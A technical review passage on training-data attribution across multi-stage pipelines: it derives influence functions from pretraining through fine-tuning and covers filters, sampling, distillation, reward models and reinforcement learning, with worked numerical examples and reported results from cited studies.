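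The workaround excludes the first few hundred steps from the attribution. If $\theta_1$ is the state after those steps, the method differentiates $\phi(A_2(\theta_1,w))$ with $\theta_1$ fixed. A text is therefore scored only for its uses after those steps, and gets no score if it appears only during them. A retraining test that starts from the same $\theta_1$ also omits these early effects, because the removed examples have already helped to produce that state. A high score in such a test therefore does not show that the method can predict the result of training without the examples from the start.

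How much this matters depends on the training run. In a run that passes over the same images many times, almost every image also appears after the initial steps. A language model may be trained on each text only once, so the earliest texts are left out entirely. These texts may be only a small share of the data, but they are used when a small change can still lead training to a different solution. Wang and colleagues' estimates of influence were also briefly high at this point. But if almost any change at the start can redirect the run, an early text's effect may have little to do with its content, and a precise score for it would be of limited use.

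Lee and colleagues' results over 400 steps suggest that starting from a partly trained model does not guarantee smoothness over a long run either. Chen and colleagues' faster approximations of MAGIC also assume that training is smooth.

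## From pretraining data to a fine-tuned model

A derivative that starts from a partly trained model leaves out the earlier training. For a fine-tuned language model, that includes pretraining, where the model usually learned most of its facts. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared BLOOM, a language model with 560 million parameters, with BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. When the models had to fill in a missing word in a factual sentence, the right answer was among BLOOM's top three guesses 25% of the time and among BLOOMZ's 26% of the time. When the same facts came as questions, the figures were 5% for BLOOM and 46% for BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ had apparently learned how to answer questions from fine-tuning, but few new facts, so an explanation of its answers has to go back to the pretraining data.

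The chain rule carries attributions from pretraining data to a fine-tuned model by multiplying a text's influence on the pretrained parameters by the fine-tuned model's sensitivity to those parameters. That sensitivity depends on how much of the pretrained model remains after fine-tuning.

### Frozen layers and a new head

In the simplest case, developers discard the last part of the pretrained network (the head), keep the remaining layers fixed and fit a new head. Let $W$ be the parameters they keep, $U$ the old head and $V$ the new one. Pretraining minimizes a loss $L_1(W,U)$ over $W$ and $U$, and fine-tuning minimizes $L_2(W,V)$ over $V$ alone. This procedure is a two-step estimator like those in econometrics. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derives the influence of a pretraining example $z$ in this setting.

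The influence on the pretrained layers is the $W$ part of the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{IF}_W(z)=-\big[H_1^{-1}\nabla\ell_1(z;W,U)\big]_W.$$

Here $H_1$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss with respect to $W$ and $U$ together. Inverting only its $W$ block would give the wrong answer, because upweighting the example also changes the old head, which affects how far $W$ moves.

The gradient of $L_2$ in $V$ stays zero at the fitted head as $W$ changes, which gives, as for any two-step estimator,

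$$\frac{dV}{dW}=-\big(\nabla^2_{VV}L_2\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{VW}L_2.$$

The chain rule then gives the head's response:

$$\mathrm{IF}_V(z)=-\underbrace{\big(\nabla^2_{VV}L_2\big)^{-1}}_{\text{fine-tuning inverse Hessian}}\;\underbrace{\nabla^2_{VW}L_2}_{\text{cross-derivative}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{IF}_W(z)}_{\text{pretraining influence}}.$$

The cross-derivative is the rate at which the fine-tuning gradient changes when the pretrained layers shift. Since the pretrained layers are also part of the final model, the influence on a measurement $\phi$ has two terms:

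$$\mathrm{IF}_\phi(z)=\nabla_W\phi^\top\,\mathrm{IF}_W(z)+\nabla_V\phi^\top\,\mathrm{IF}_V(z).$$

The two terms can cancel. Suppose the pretrained part computes a feature of size $W=2$ and the model outputs $VW$, where $V$ is the head. Fine-tuning fits this output to a target of 6 under squared error, so $V=3$. If a pretraining example raises $W$ by 0.01, the output rises by 0.03 through the direct term. Refitting the head then lowers $V$ by about 0.015, which lowers the output by 0.03. The total effect is zero because the refitted head can undo any change in the feature's scale. Holding the head fixed in the calculation would wrongly attribute the 0.03 rise to the example.

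The fine-tuning step here often meets the conditions of the implicit function theorem. If the new head is a single layer with a standard loss and some weight decay, the fitting problem is convex and has one minimum. Pretraining a deep network does not meet these conditions, so $\mathrm{IF}_W$ has all the problems of a one-stage influence function. The same derivation formally applies to LoRA, although LoRA's added parameters may have flat directions of their own.

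To compute the scores for one test example, Chen and colleagues solve a system of equations with the fine-tuning Hessian, then one with the pretraining Hessian, and take the dot product of the result with each pretraining example's gradient. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, scoring all the pretraining images took 230 seconds on one GPU.

Because training may stop where some curvatures are negative, they replace the system $Hx=b$ with $H^2x=Hb$, which has the same solution but a matrix without negative eigenvalues. When they add damping $\lambda$ to $H^2$, a direction of curvature $\sigma$ gets the weight $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. Directions with zero curvature therefore get zero weight, whereas the usual damping gives them the largest weight. The weight has the same sign as the curvature, so the predicted movement in directions of negative curvature can still be backwards.

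### When fine-tuning updates every parameter

Fine-tuning a language model often updates all of its parameters, so the pretrained parameters $\theta_1$ serve only as a starting point. If fine-tuning converged to a unique minimum, it would reach the same final parameters from any starting point, and their derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ would be zero. Zero would be correct, because removing a pretraining text would not change the final model.

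The influence of pretraining data therefore depends on how much of it fine-tuning erases. Suppose pretraining returns the mean of 1, 2, 5 and 8, which is 4. Fine-tuning then fits the numbers 5 and 7 by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step halves the distance to their mean of 6, so two steps end at 5.5. Without the 8, pretraining would have returned 2.67 and fine-tuning 5.17. The difference shrinks from 1.33 after pretraining to 0.33 after two steps of fine-tuning, and would be about 0.001 after ten.

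For a run of $K$ fine-tuning steps with plain gradient descent, the exact sensitivity is the product

$$\frac{\partial\theta_2}{\partial\theta_1}=(I-\eta_{K-1}H_{K-1})\cdots(I-\eta_1H_1)(I-\eta_0H_0),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $H_k$ is now the Hessian of the fine-tuning batch at step $k$. Fine-tuning quickly removes a perturbation in a direction of high curvature and hardly affects one in a nearly flat direction.

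Pretraining can also determine which of several minima fine-tuning reaches. The derivative does not capture this, because a small enough change in one text's weight does not move training to another minimum. Pretraining as a whole can therefore have a large effect even when every pretraining text has a low influence score. Lee and colleagues replaced an entire pretraining dataset, swapping web text for code, and there is no reason to expect a sum of derivatives to predict the effect of such a change.

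### Two estimates of what survives

Since the exact product is expensive to compute for a large model, researchers have approximated it in two ways. Chen and colleagues assume that fine-tuning looks for a low loss close to the pretrained parameters. Bao and colleagues adopt this idea for language models and write it as

$$\theta_2=\arg\min_\theta\;L_2(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta_1\|^2.$$

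No such penalty was part of the actual fine-tuning. It stands in for the fact that training starts at $\theta_1$ and does not move far. Differentiating the condition for a minimum gives $(H_2+\alpha I)\,d\theta_2=\alpha\,d\theta_1$, where $H_2$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_2$. The influence of a pretraining example is then

$$\mathrm{IF}_\phi(z)=-\nabla\phi(\theta_2)^\top\;\alpha\,(H_2+\alpha I)^{-1}\;H_1^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_1(z;\theta_1).$$

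In a direction of curvature $\sigma$, a fraction $\alpha/(\sigma+\alpha)$ of the perturbation survives. (Chen and colleagues write the penalty without the factor ½, so their $\alpha$ of 0.01 corresponds to 0.02 here.)

The alternative is SOURCE, which approximates the product of training steps by averaging the curvature over each segment of training. If pretraining is one segment and fine-tuning another, the response of the final parameters to the weight of a pretraining example is

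$$-\frac{1}{n_1}\;e^{-\eta_2K_2\bar H_2}\;\big(I-e^{-\eta_1K_1\bar H_1}\big)\bar H_1^{-1}\,\bar g_1.$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to pretraining and fine-tuning, $n_1$ is the number of pretraining examples, and $\bar g_1$ is the example's average gradient during pretraining. The first matrix is the forgetting factor. In a direction of curvature $\sigma$, a fraction $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ of the perturbation remains after $K$ steps of fine-tuning at learning rate $\eta$.

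This factor depends on the optimizer. For gradient descent with the usual momentum of 0.9, Bae and colleagues multiply the learning rate in the factor by ten. For an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient by a matrix $P$, the factor becomes $e^{-\eta KPH}$, so forgetting depends on the rescaled curvature.

With $\eta K=10$, the surviving fractions are:

| Curvature $\sigma$ | Forgetting factor | Penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | Penalty, $\alpha=0.0001$ |
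|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.091 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.0099 |

With $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty agrees with the forgetting factor in the flatter direction but lets through 2,000 times as much in the steep one. With $\alpha=0.0001$, the two are within a factor of about two in the steep direction, but the penalty passes only about one ninetieth as much in the flatter one. For the two to agree, $\alpha$ would have to equal

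$$\frac{\sigma}{e^{\eta K\sigma}-1},$$

which is 0.000045 for the steep direction and 0.095 for the flatter one, so no single value works for both.

The choice of $\alpha$ can also change the ranking of texts. Suppose text A shifts the pretrained parameters by 20 in the steep direction, text B shifts them by 1 in the flatter direction, and the measurement is equally sensitive to both directions. With $\alpha=0.1$, the effects are 1.8 for A and 0.9 for B. With $\alpha=0.0001$, they are 0.002 and 0.01, so B ranks first. B also ranks first under the forgetting factor, by a much wider margin.

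The penalty's fraction equals the average forgetting factor over runs whose total training $\eta K$ is exponentially distributed with mean $1/\alpha$. When $\alpha=0.1$, so much survives in the steep direction because the average includes some very short runs. An $\alpha$ of 0.0001 corresponds to an average $\eta K$ of 10,000, a thousand times as much fine-tuning as in the table.

Bao and colleagues check the assumption of closeness on two pairs of models. In both, the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. With $\alpha=0.0001$, the penalty would add only 0.018 to BLOOMZ's fine-tuning loss of 1.61. The penalty is therefore compatible with the final weights, but these measurements do not determine $\alpha$ or show that the starting point affected where training ended. If the fine-tuning loss were convex and its only minimum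 were close to the pretrained weights, the true sensitivity to the starting point would still be zero after convergence.

The forgetting factor has no free constant of this kind because it uses the learning rate and the number of steps, which developers know. But SOURCE assumes that curvature is constant within each segment, which is a strong assumption if one segment covers all of pretraining. Fine-tuning can amplify a perturbation under the exact product, but not under either estimate if the Gauss-Newton matrix is used for the curvature.

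### Applying the one-stage formula at the fine-tuned parameters

A tempting shortcut is to take the fine-tuned model and compute a pretraining text's influence as if there had been only one stage:

$$-\nabla\phi(\theta_2)^\top H_2^{-1}\nabla\ell_1(z;\theta_2).$$

This formula gives the derivative of the fine-tuned parameters for a different change, in which someone adds the pretraining text to the *fine-tuning* data and trains to a minimum. It also uses the text's gradient at $\theta_2$, although the text affected the model earlier, during pretraining.

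The example with the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 8 shows the effect of this error. The table shows how removing each number from the pretraining data changes the final parameter, which is 5.5. The one-stage column scales each score by the number of pretraining examples, which is four.

| Number removed | One-stage formula at 5.5 | Chain rule | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.125 | +0.188 | +0.250 |
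| 2 | +0.875 | +0.125 | +0.167 |
| 5 | +0.125 | −0.063 | −0.083 |
| 8 | −0.625 | −0.250 | −0.333 |

The one-stage formula overestimates most of the effects and gets the sign wrong for the 5. That number pulled the parameter up from 4 during pretraining, but it is below the final value of 5.5, so its gradient there points down. The chain rule gets every sign right, and its remaining error comes from treating the full removal of an example as a small change.

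The one-stage formula still ranks the four numbers correctly. With a single parameter and squared error, moving the parameter from 4 to 5.5 shifts every gradient by the same amount, and ignoring the forgetting factor rescales all effects equally. In a network, fine-tuning preserves a different fraction in each of many directions, so the formula can also get the order wrong.

The shortcut is unavailable when fine-tuning replaces the output layer. For example, a model fine-tuned to sort texts into two categories no longer predicts the next word, so there is no pretraining loss to differentiate.

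### Tests against retraining

Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on small convolutional networks. For CIFAR-10, they pretrained a network to tell birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the other eight classes. For MNIST, they pretrained on the digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned on 5,000 images of the other six digits. They then removed individual pretraining images, repeated both stages, and compared the change in the total test loss with the prediction. The Pearson correlations were:

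| Dataset | Pretrained layers | Curvature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frozen | Hessians | 0.62 |
| MNIST | Frozen | Hessians | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Updated | Hessians and penalty | 0.40 |
| MNIST | Frozen | Identity matrices | 0.17 |

The two MNIST results show that the inverse Hessians contribute useful information. The two CIFAR-10 results fit the expectation that updating every layer makes prediction harder, although the runs also differed in the number of fine-tuning steps. A correlation of 0.40 means the scores account for about 16% of the variation in the actual changes.

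In these warm-start tests, Chen and colleagues restarted from the original models' weights and ran only 100 steps on MNIST and 1,000 to 6,000 steps per stage on CIFAR-10. The correlations therefore do not measure how well the scores would predict the result of training both stages from scratch without an image.

In a practical test, removing the 10% of pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy on the eight new CIFAR-10 classes only slightly, from 58.15% to 58.36%. Removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. The improvement amounts to about 17 of the 8,000 test images and could be noise between runs.

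In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues examined how the predicted influence depends on the fine-tuning task. With frozen layers, its average size was 0.055 when the second task was again birds against frogs, and 0.025 when it was cars against deer. With updated layers, tripling both the fine-tuning data and the number of steps reduced the average from 0.22 to 0.15. One would expect forgetting to cause a drop, but the penalty formula does not contain the number of steps, so this drop must have come from changes in the gradients and curvature at the end of training. Chen and colleagues did not check the scores by retraining in either experiment.

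Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on two two-stage tasks. In the first, a small network learned to recognize handwritten digits, training for 20 passes on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees and then for 10 on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the second, an image classifier trained for 30 passes on photographs, cartoons and sketches and then for 10 on art paintings. In both tasks, they examined how the first-stage data affected predictions on images like those in the second stage.

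For each task, they drew 100 random subsets, each containing half of the data, and retrained 20 times on each subset with different seeds, or 2,000 two-stage runs per task. SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than the other methods, and its score from a single training run was typically higher than theirs when averaged over ten runs. It was also better at finding first-stage digits whose removal made the network misclassify a given test image.

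The competing methods included influence functions and TRAK, which Bae and colleagues applied to the pooled data because neither can separate the stages. The result shows that treating the stages separately helps, but not whether the forgetting factor is better than a penalty. Both stages used the same labels, so the tasks were more alike than next-word prediction and instruction following. The image classifier also had an earlier stage, since it started from pretrained parameters, and the test did not attribute anything to the data from that stage.

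An experiment with one training stage gives some evidence about forgetting. HYDRA, an older method, sets the Hessian to zero when it differentiates through training, in effect assuming that later steps erase nothing. On a dataset of clothing images, Bae and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.16 for HYDRA, 0.30 for influence functions and 0.46 for SOURCE, each with one training run. Averaging over ten runs raised HYDRA's score only to 0.17, so noise from using one run does not explain the gap.

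### Finding the source of a fact

Bao and colleagues apply the penalty formula to language models with up to three billion parameters. They use EK-FAC for both curvature matrices. Each score is then the dot product of the pretraining text's gradient, multiplied by the inverse pretraining matrix, and the measurement's gradient, multiplied by the inverse fine-tuning matrix. They omit the leading factor $\alpha$ because it multiplies every score equally. Without it, the scores can still rank texts but can't predict the size of an effect.

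In their main test, Bao and colleagues check whether the scores can find sentences that state a fact. They give BLOOMZ a question, such as where a certain person was born, and each method ranks several hundred candidate sentences by their influence on the answer. The candidates include the sentences that state the fact, sentences with similar wording, sentences about the same answer, and random ones. They ran three trials with 200 questions each.

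With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the two-stage scores were better at finding the right sentences than the one-stage formula, a plain dot product of gradients, or a search for shared words. With damping of $10^{-4}$, the two-stage and one-stage scores differed only slightly from the dot product, because strong damping cancels the effect of the curvature. Even the best results were far from perfect.

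Bao and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as part of the damping on the fine-tuning matrix, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed the damping. With a penalty of $\alpha=10^{-8}$, only a millionth of a perturbation survives in a direction of curvature 0.01. Taken literally, this setting, which retrieved facts well, implies that fine-tuning erases almost all of a pretraining text's effect in such directions. The retrieval test cannot reveal this because it depends only on the ranking.

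The test involves no retraining, so it measures whether high-scoring sentences state the fact, not whether BLOOMZ would answer differently without them. The candidate sentences come from a separate collection that stands in for the pretraining data. The Wikipedia articles BLOOM trained on cover most of the collection's facts and include 97% of the answers, but the model may have learned any particular fact elsewhere. For more than half of the questions, the right answer is not among BLOOMZ's top three guesses, so it is unclear what would count as a source of the answer.

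A case study with Dolly, a three-billion-parameter model, shows why a text's relevance to an answer doesn't prove that it caused the answer. When asked where fortune cookies originated, Dolly answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score was about fortune cookies, but it states that they are not a tradition in China and probably came from Japanese immigrants to the United States. The article may still have strengthened the association between fortune cookies and China, but only retraining without it could show whether it did. Its relevance is also weak evidence for the formula, because Bao and colleagues had first narrowed the candidates to texts similar in meaning to the question.

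They could not compare their method with SOURCE because no implementation was available. The penalty and the forgetting factor each have some support, but these experiments do not show which better predicts the results of retraining.

### How errors combine

Relative errors compound when estimates are multiplied. If the estimated influence on the pretrained parameters and the estimated surviving fraction are each 20% too large, the final score is 44% too large. A third stage with the same error would bring this to 73%. An overestimate and an underestimate can partly cancel. The ranking of texts stays the same if an error scales every score equally, but it can change if the error differs between directions in parameter space, as it can with a poor choice of $\alpha$.

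The forgetting factor is also sensitive to errors in the curvature, because the curvature appears in an exponent. If $\eta K\sigma=10$, overestimating the curvature by 10% reduces the estimated surviving fraction to 37% of its correct value. If $\eta K\sigma=0.1$, the same error reduces it by only 1%. The largest relative errors thus occur in steep directions, where little influence survives, so they matter mainly for texts whose influence lies almost entirely in those directions.

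Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula needs two inverse curvature matrices, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning, and EK-FAC only approximates each. They tested EK-FAC on a small language model with one training stage, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those of a slower iterative solver, which they took as the reference. With two approximate inverses, agreement with an exact calculation could be even lower. Any difference between the exact formula and the result of retraining is a further source of error.

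A pretraining text also acts on the model much earlier than a fine-tuning text does, so the error of the linear approximation can build up over many more updates. Even in fine-tuning alone, when Deng and colleagues raised the learning rate for their Llama model from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $6\times10^{-6}$, the rank correlation with retraining fell from 0.67 to 0.28.

They also derive an estimate of the error for each example that requires no retraining. In their tests, its rank correlation with the actual error in the predicted parameters was 0.83 to 0.89. A similar estimate for a whole pipeline could show users which pretraining scores to distrust, but these experiments cover only one stage at a time.

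The chain rule allows a different method for each stage. MAGIC's backward pass could run through fine-tuning alone to compute the exact sensitivity of the measurement to the pretrained parameters. Combining this sensitivity with an approximate pretraining influence would avoid the choice between a penalty and an average forgetting factor. The result would still contain the errors of the pretraining influence, and extending the exact derivative back through all of pretraining would encounter the instability that Lee and colleagues found in long runs.

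*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses Bayesian influence functions to track how influence changes over the stages of a single pretraining run. It checks the method by leave-one-out retraining in a toy model and then applies it to the Pythia language models. *STRIDE* (2026) describes the effect of training data as shifts in a model's internal activations instead of its parameters. It presents this as one framework for both pretraining and fine-tuning, but its benchmarks are for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

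Even within fine-tuning, influence scores can be a poor guide to the effects of changing the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded poorly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data. It also describes an earlier attempt to change a model's behaviour by altering influential training examples. This worked reliably only for image models, and it had less effect on language models the longer they trained.

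## Stages that pass on samples, labels or choices

A fine-tuning run starts from the pretrained parameters, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Many other stages pass on discrete outputs. For example, a teacher model writes text on which developers train a student model, a filter keeps or drops documents, or a person picks one of several saved checkpoints. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot on those answers and scores.

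### Why the derivative is zero

Suppose a filter keeps a document if its quality score is above 0.5. The score is the mean of the ratings people gave three similar documents: 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6, so the filter keeps the document and a language model trains on it. Without the rating of 0.9, the score would be 0.45, so the filter would reject the document and the model would not train on it.

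The derivative doesn't capture this effect. If the first rating has weight $w$, the score is $(0.9w+0.9)/(w+2)$, which stays above 0.5 until $w$ falls to 0.25, so the language model's training data don't change before then. At $w=1$, the chain rule multiplies the score's response to the rating (0.1) by the filter's response to the score (zero). At $w=0.25$ the training data change abruptly and there is no derivative. Conservative gradients don't help, because they apply to functions with kinks but not to functions with jumps.

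Random sampling creates the same problem. Suppose a teacher model generates text A with probability 0.6 and text B otherwise. The computer draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and outputs A if $u<0.6$. If $u=0.55$, a tiny change to the teacher doesn't change the output, but if removing a training example lowers the probability to 0.5, the output switches to B. For a fixed $u$, the derivative of the output with respect to the teacher's weights is therefore zero at almost all weight values. Always choosing the most likely word doesn't avoid this, because that choice also depends on a threshold.

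Such jumps are likely in long texts. If removing an example shifted 0.001 of probability from one candidate word to another at each position, a 1,000-word text would have a 63% chance of at least one word changing, and every later word would then depend on the changed one.

Developers can sometimes make the hand-over smooth by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next word in a fixed text, or by weighting documents according to their quality scores instead of dropping some. The ordinary chain rule then applies, but to the modified pipeline rather than the original.

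### The score-function identity

The average result over many random draws can be smooth even when each single result jumps. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a teacher with parameters $\theta$ writes text $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the measurement on a student trained on $x$. The expected measurement is $\sum_x p_\theta(x)f(x)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$, so

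$$\nabla_\theta\,E[f(x)]=\sum_x f(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=E\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

This is the score-function identity. It requires the teacher's probabilities to be differentiable but places no such requirement on $f$, so the student's training need not be smooth. If the student also starts from the teacher's parameters, $f$ depends directly on $\theta$, and the term $E[\nabla_\theta f]$ must be added.

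In the example with texts A and B, let the student score 1 after A and 0 after B. Treat the probability $p=0.6$ of writing A as the teacher's only parameter. The derivative of the log-probability is $1/p=1.67$ for A and $-1/(1-p)=-2.5$ for B. The identity gives

$$0.6\times1\times1.67+0.4\times0\times(-2.5)=1,$$

which is correct, because the expected score is $p$ itself. The chain rule works again from here. If extra weight on one of the teacher's training examples raises $p$ at a rate of 0.1, it raises the student's expected score at the same rate.

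Suppose that removing the example does lower $p$ from 0.6 to 0.5. If each run uses the same random number before and after the removal, the student's score stays the same in nine runs out of ten and falls from 1 to 0 in the other. The predicted change of $-0.1$ is exactly right on average, but no individual run changes by that amount, so the identity gives only the average effect across runs.

The estimates are also noisy. One trained student gives an estimate of 1.67 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.82 around the true value of 1. The estimates get much noisier when the teacher writes more texts. If it writes 1,000 texts independently and the student's score is the share of A's, the derivative is still 1, but the estimate contains the sum of 1,000 log-derivatives and has a standard deviation of about 39. Reducing this to 0.1 would require averaging over about 150,000 students.

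Subtracting a constant from every score can greatly reduce the standard deviation. The expected value doesn't change, because the log-derivatives average to zero. With the mean score of 0.6 as the constant, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4, and 200 students are enough, though each still requires a training run.

A deterministic filter has no random draws to average over, but randomness in its training may provide some. If different seeds add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the quality score of 0.6, the filter keeps the document in 84% of runs. Removing the rating of 0.9 lowers this rate by 53 percentage points. The derivative gives the right direction but a drop of only 24 points. When a person picks a checkpoint, nobody knows the probability of each choice, so we would have to model the person's choices before we could compute a derivative.

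Labels cause the same trouble when they feed a database query. If a query counts the customers that a model predicts will leave, the count changes in whole steps, while the sum of their predicted probabilities changes smoothly. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) presents Rain, a system that takes a user's complaint about a query result and returns a small set of training examples whose removal should fix the result. Finding the smallest such set by brute force would take an exponential number of retrainings. Rain uses influence functions to choose candidates, and its number of retrainings grows only linearly.

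### Preference data and reward models

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. This is ordinary supervised training, so the usual influence formula applies. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) computes how each pair affects the reward model's loss on a validation set. The meaning of the scores depends on the validation set. If experts made the validation comparisons, for instance, the scores show which of the other labelers' judgements agree with the experts' approach.

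These scores stop at the reward model. A pair can change its validation loss without affecting the chatbot, for instance if the chatbot never writes answers of that kind. To go further, consider one step of reinforcement learning, which moves the chatbot's parameters by

$$\eta\,E\big[\rho(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A small change in the reward model changes $\rho(x)$ smoothly, and so changes this step smoothly. But the slightly different chatbot then writes different answers for the next step, and that hand-over is a random sample. If developers instead use the reward model to pick the best of several answers, the first step already contains a jump.

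No one appears to have published a test of the whole pipeline. Such a test would require removing preference pairs, retraining the reward model, repeating the reinforcement learning and comparing the resulting chatbot with a prediction.

### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a policy (the model that chooses actions) generates its own training data. In each round, the current policy acts and fills a buffer with records of what happened, and training then updates the policy on that buffer. A record therefore affects later training both through the parameters and through the data that the changed policy collects.

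In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the second effect by attributing only within a round, where the buffer is fixed. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one round. A record's score is the dot product of its training gradient with the gradient of a target. Their target for measuring performance is the average of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)$, where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ and the advantage $\hat A$ estimates how much better the action is than the policy's average.

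The most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, a small navigation game, Hu and colleagues re-estimated the advantages by continuing the game many times from the same position. For many harmful records, the original advantage had the wrong sign, so training had rewarded bad moves or punished good ones.

They then removed records with negative scores and retrained single rounds, which consistently improved the policy. Filtering in every round cut the number of rounds needed to match standard training by 20% to 67%, while removing random records made training worse. They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. Filtering discarded about half the records, and training reached the same result in about a quarter of the usual time.

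The scores identify records worth removing, but they don't predict what the final policy would have been without those records. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some, probably because the records' effects aren't additive.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the attribution across rounds by adding the score-function identity to the response recursion. In a later round, the response of the parameters to a record's weight follows

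$$r_{k+1}=(I-\eta H_k)\,r_k+B_k\,r_{\text{start}},\qquad B_k=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x\in\text{batch}}\nabla_\theta\ell(x;\theta_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(x;\theta_{\text{start}})^\top.$$

The first term is the same as in supervised training. In the second term, $r_{\text{start}}$ is the response of the policy that collected the round's data, $\theta_{\text{start}}$ are its parameters, and $b$ is the batch size. The loss gradient replaces $f$ in the identity, and one backward pass still scores every record.

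To simplify the calculation, Liu and colleagues estimate each expectation from the one batch that training used, which makes the estimates noisy. They also replace $\log p(x)$ with the log-probability of the action alone, which leaves out the policy's effect on which situations come up. PPO's usual limit on policy changes creates kinks in the objective, so they use a version with a smooth penalty.

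Their main test covers two consecutive rounds on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each. For each subset they repeated training 32 times, with the changed policy collecting new data, and averaged the results. The linear datamodeling scores (LDS) were:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products of gradients | 0.06 | 0.14 |
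| Recursion without the sampling term | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Recursion with the sampling term | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Following the parameters across rounds helps, but all the scores are low, and the sampling term makes no difference. Perhaps the records had little effect on later data, or one batch is too small to measure the effect. In FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher, Liu and colleagues removed single records and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 with the sampling term and 0.46 without it. The second figure has a standard error of 0.16, so the difference is suggestive at best.

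They also prove that the sampling term stays small relative to the rest under certain conditions, including bounded gradients and a learning rate that shrinks from round to round, but they leave open when it would dominate. Their filtering method drops the term and uses the simpler recursion over windows of at most five rounds. On average, it needed 43% less data than standard training to reach the same performance. The full training runs lasted 50 to 500 rounds, and nobody has checked predictions over a run of that length with the data collected afresh.

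Keeping the later data fixed allows an exact answer to a narrower question. *D'BEAST* (2026), a study of driving agents, replays a fixed log of experience and removes either a whole update or only the penalty for a dangerous event. This shows what the agent would have learned from the same experiences, but not how its experiences would have differed. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses influence scores to filter the answers that a language model generates during PPO, and describes attribution for this phase of training as a critical gap.

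When robots learn from human demonstrations, the training set is fixed and the sampling happens at the end, when the policy's performance is measured. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines a demonstration's performance influence as the derivative of the policy's expected return with respect to the demonstration's weight. The return depends on how the world reacts to the robot, which nobody can differentiate. The score-function identity avoids this problem because the world's reactions do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability, leaving the robot's action probabilities and the returns from trial runs. *CUPID* (2025) uses performance influence to choose which demonstrations to keep or add, and estimates the effect of a set by averaging over its members.

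### Distillation and synthetic data

When a student model learns only from a teacher model's text, the teacher's training data can affect the student only through that text. If one removes an example from the teacher's data but keeps the teacher's existing text, the student stays the same. A useful test has to retrain the teacher without the example, generate new text with the retrained teacher, and train a new student on that text.

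In the A and B example, the effect to detect is a drop of 0.1 in the student's average score. Measuring it with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 students with the example and 200 without it. Using the same random number for both students in a pair reduces this to about 36 pairs, because most pairs then do not differ. The saving would be smaller for long texts, since one changed word alters everything after it.

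There appears to be no published test of this kind against an influence estimate. Most work on attribution through distillation is instead about identifying which teacher a student learned from. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) identifies the teacher from patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in the student's writing, with accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares a student's answers with those of candidate teachers, even after the student has been trained further, and can leave the teacher unidentified. Neither method identifies particular examples in the teacher's training data.

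Tracing single examples may be especially hard after distillation. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that student image generators do not memorize individual images from the teacher's training set, but that their outputs as a whole are closer to that set than to comparable images outside it. This similarity can show that a collection of images was used, but not how the student would differ without one of them.

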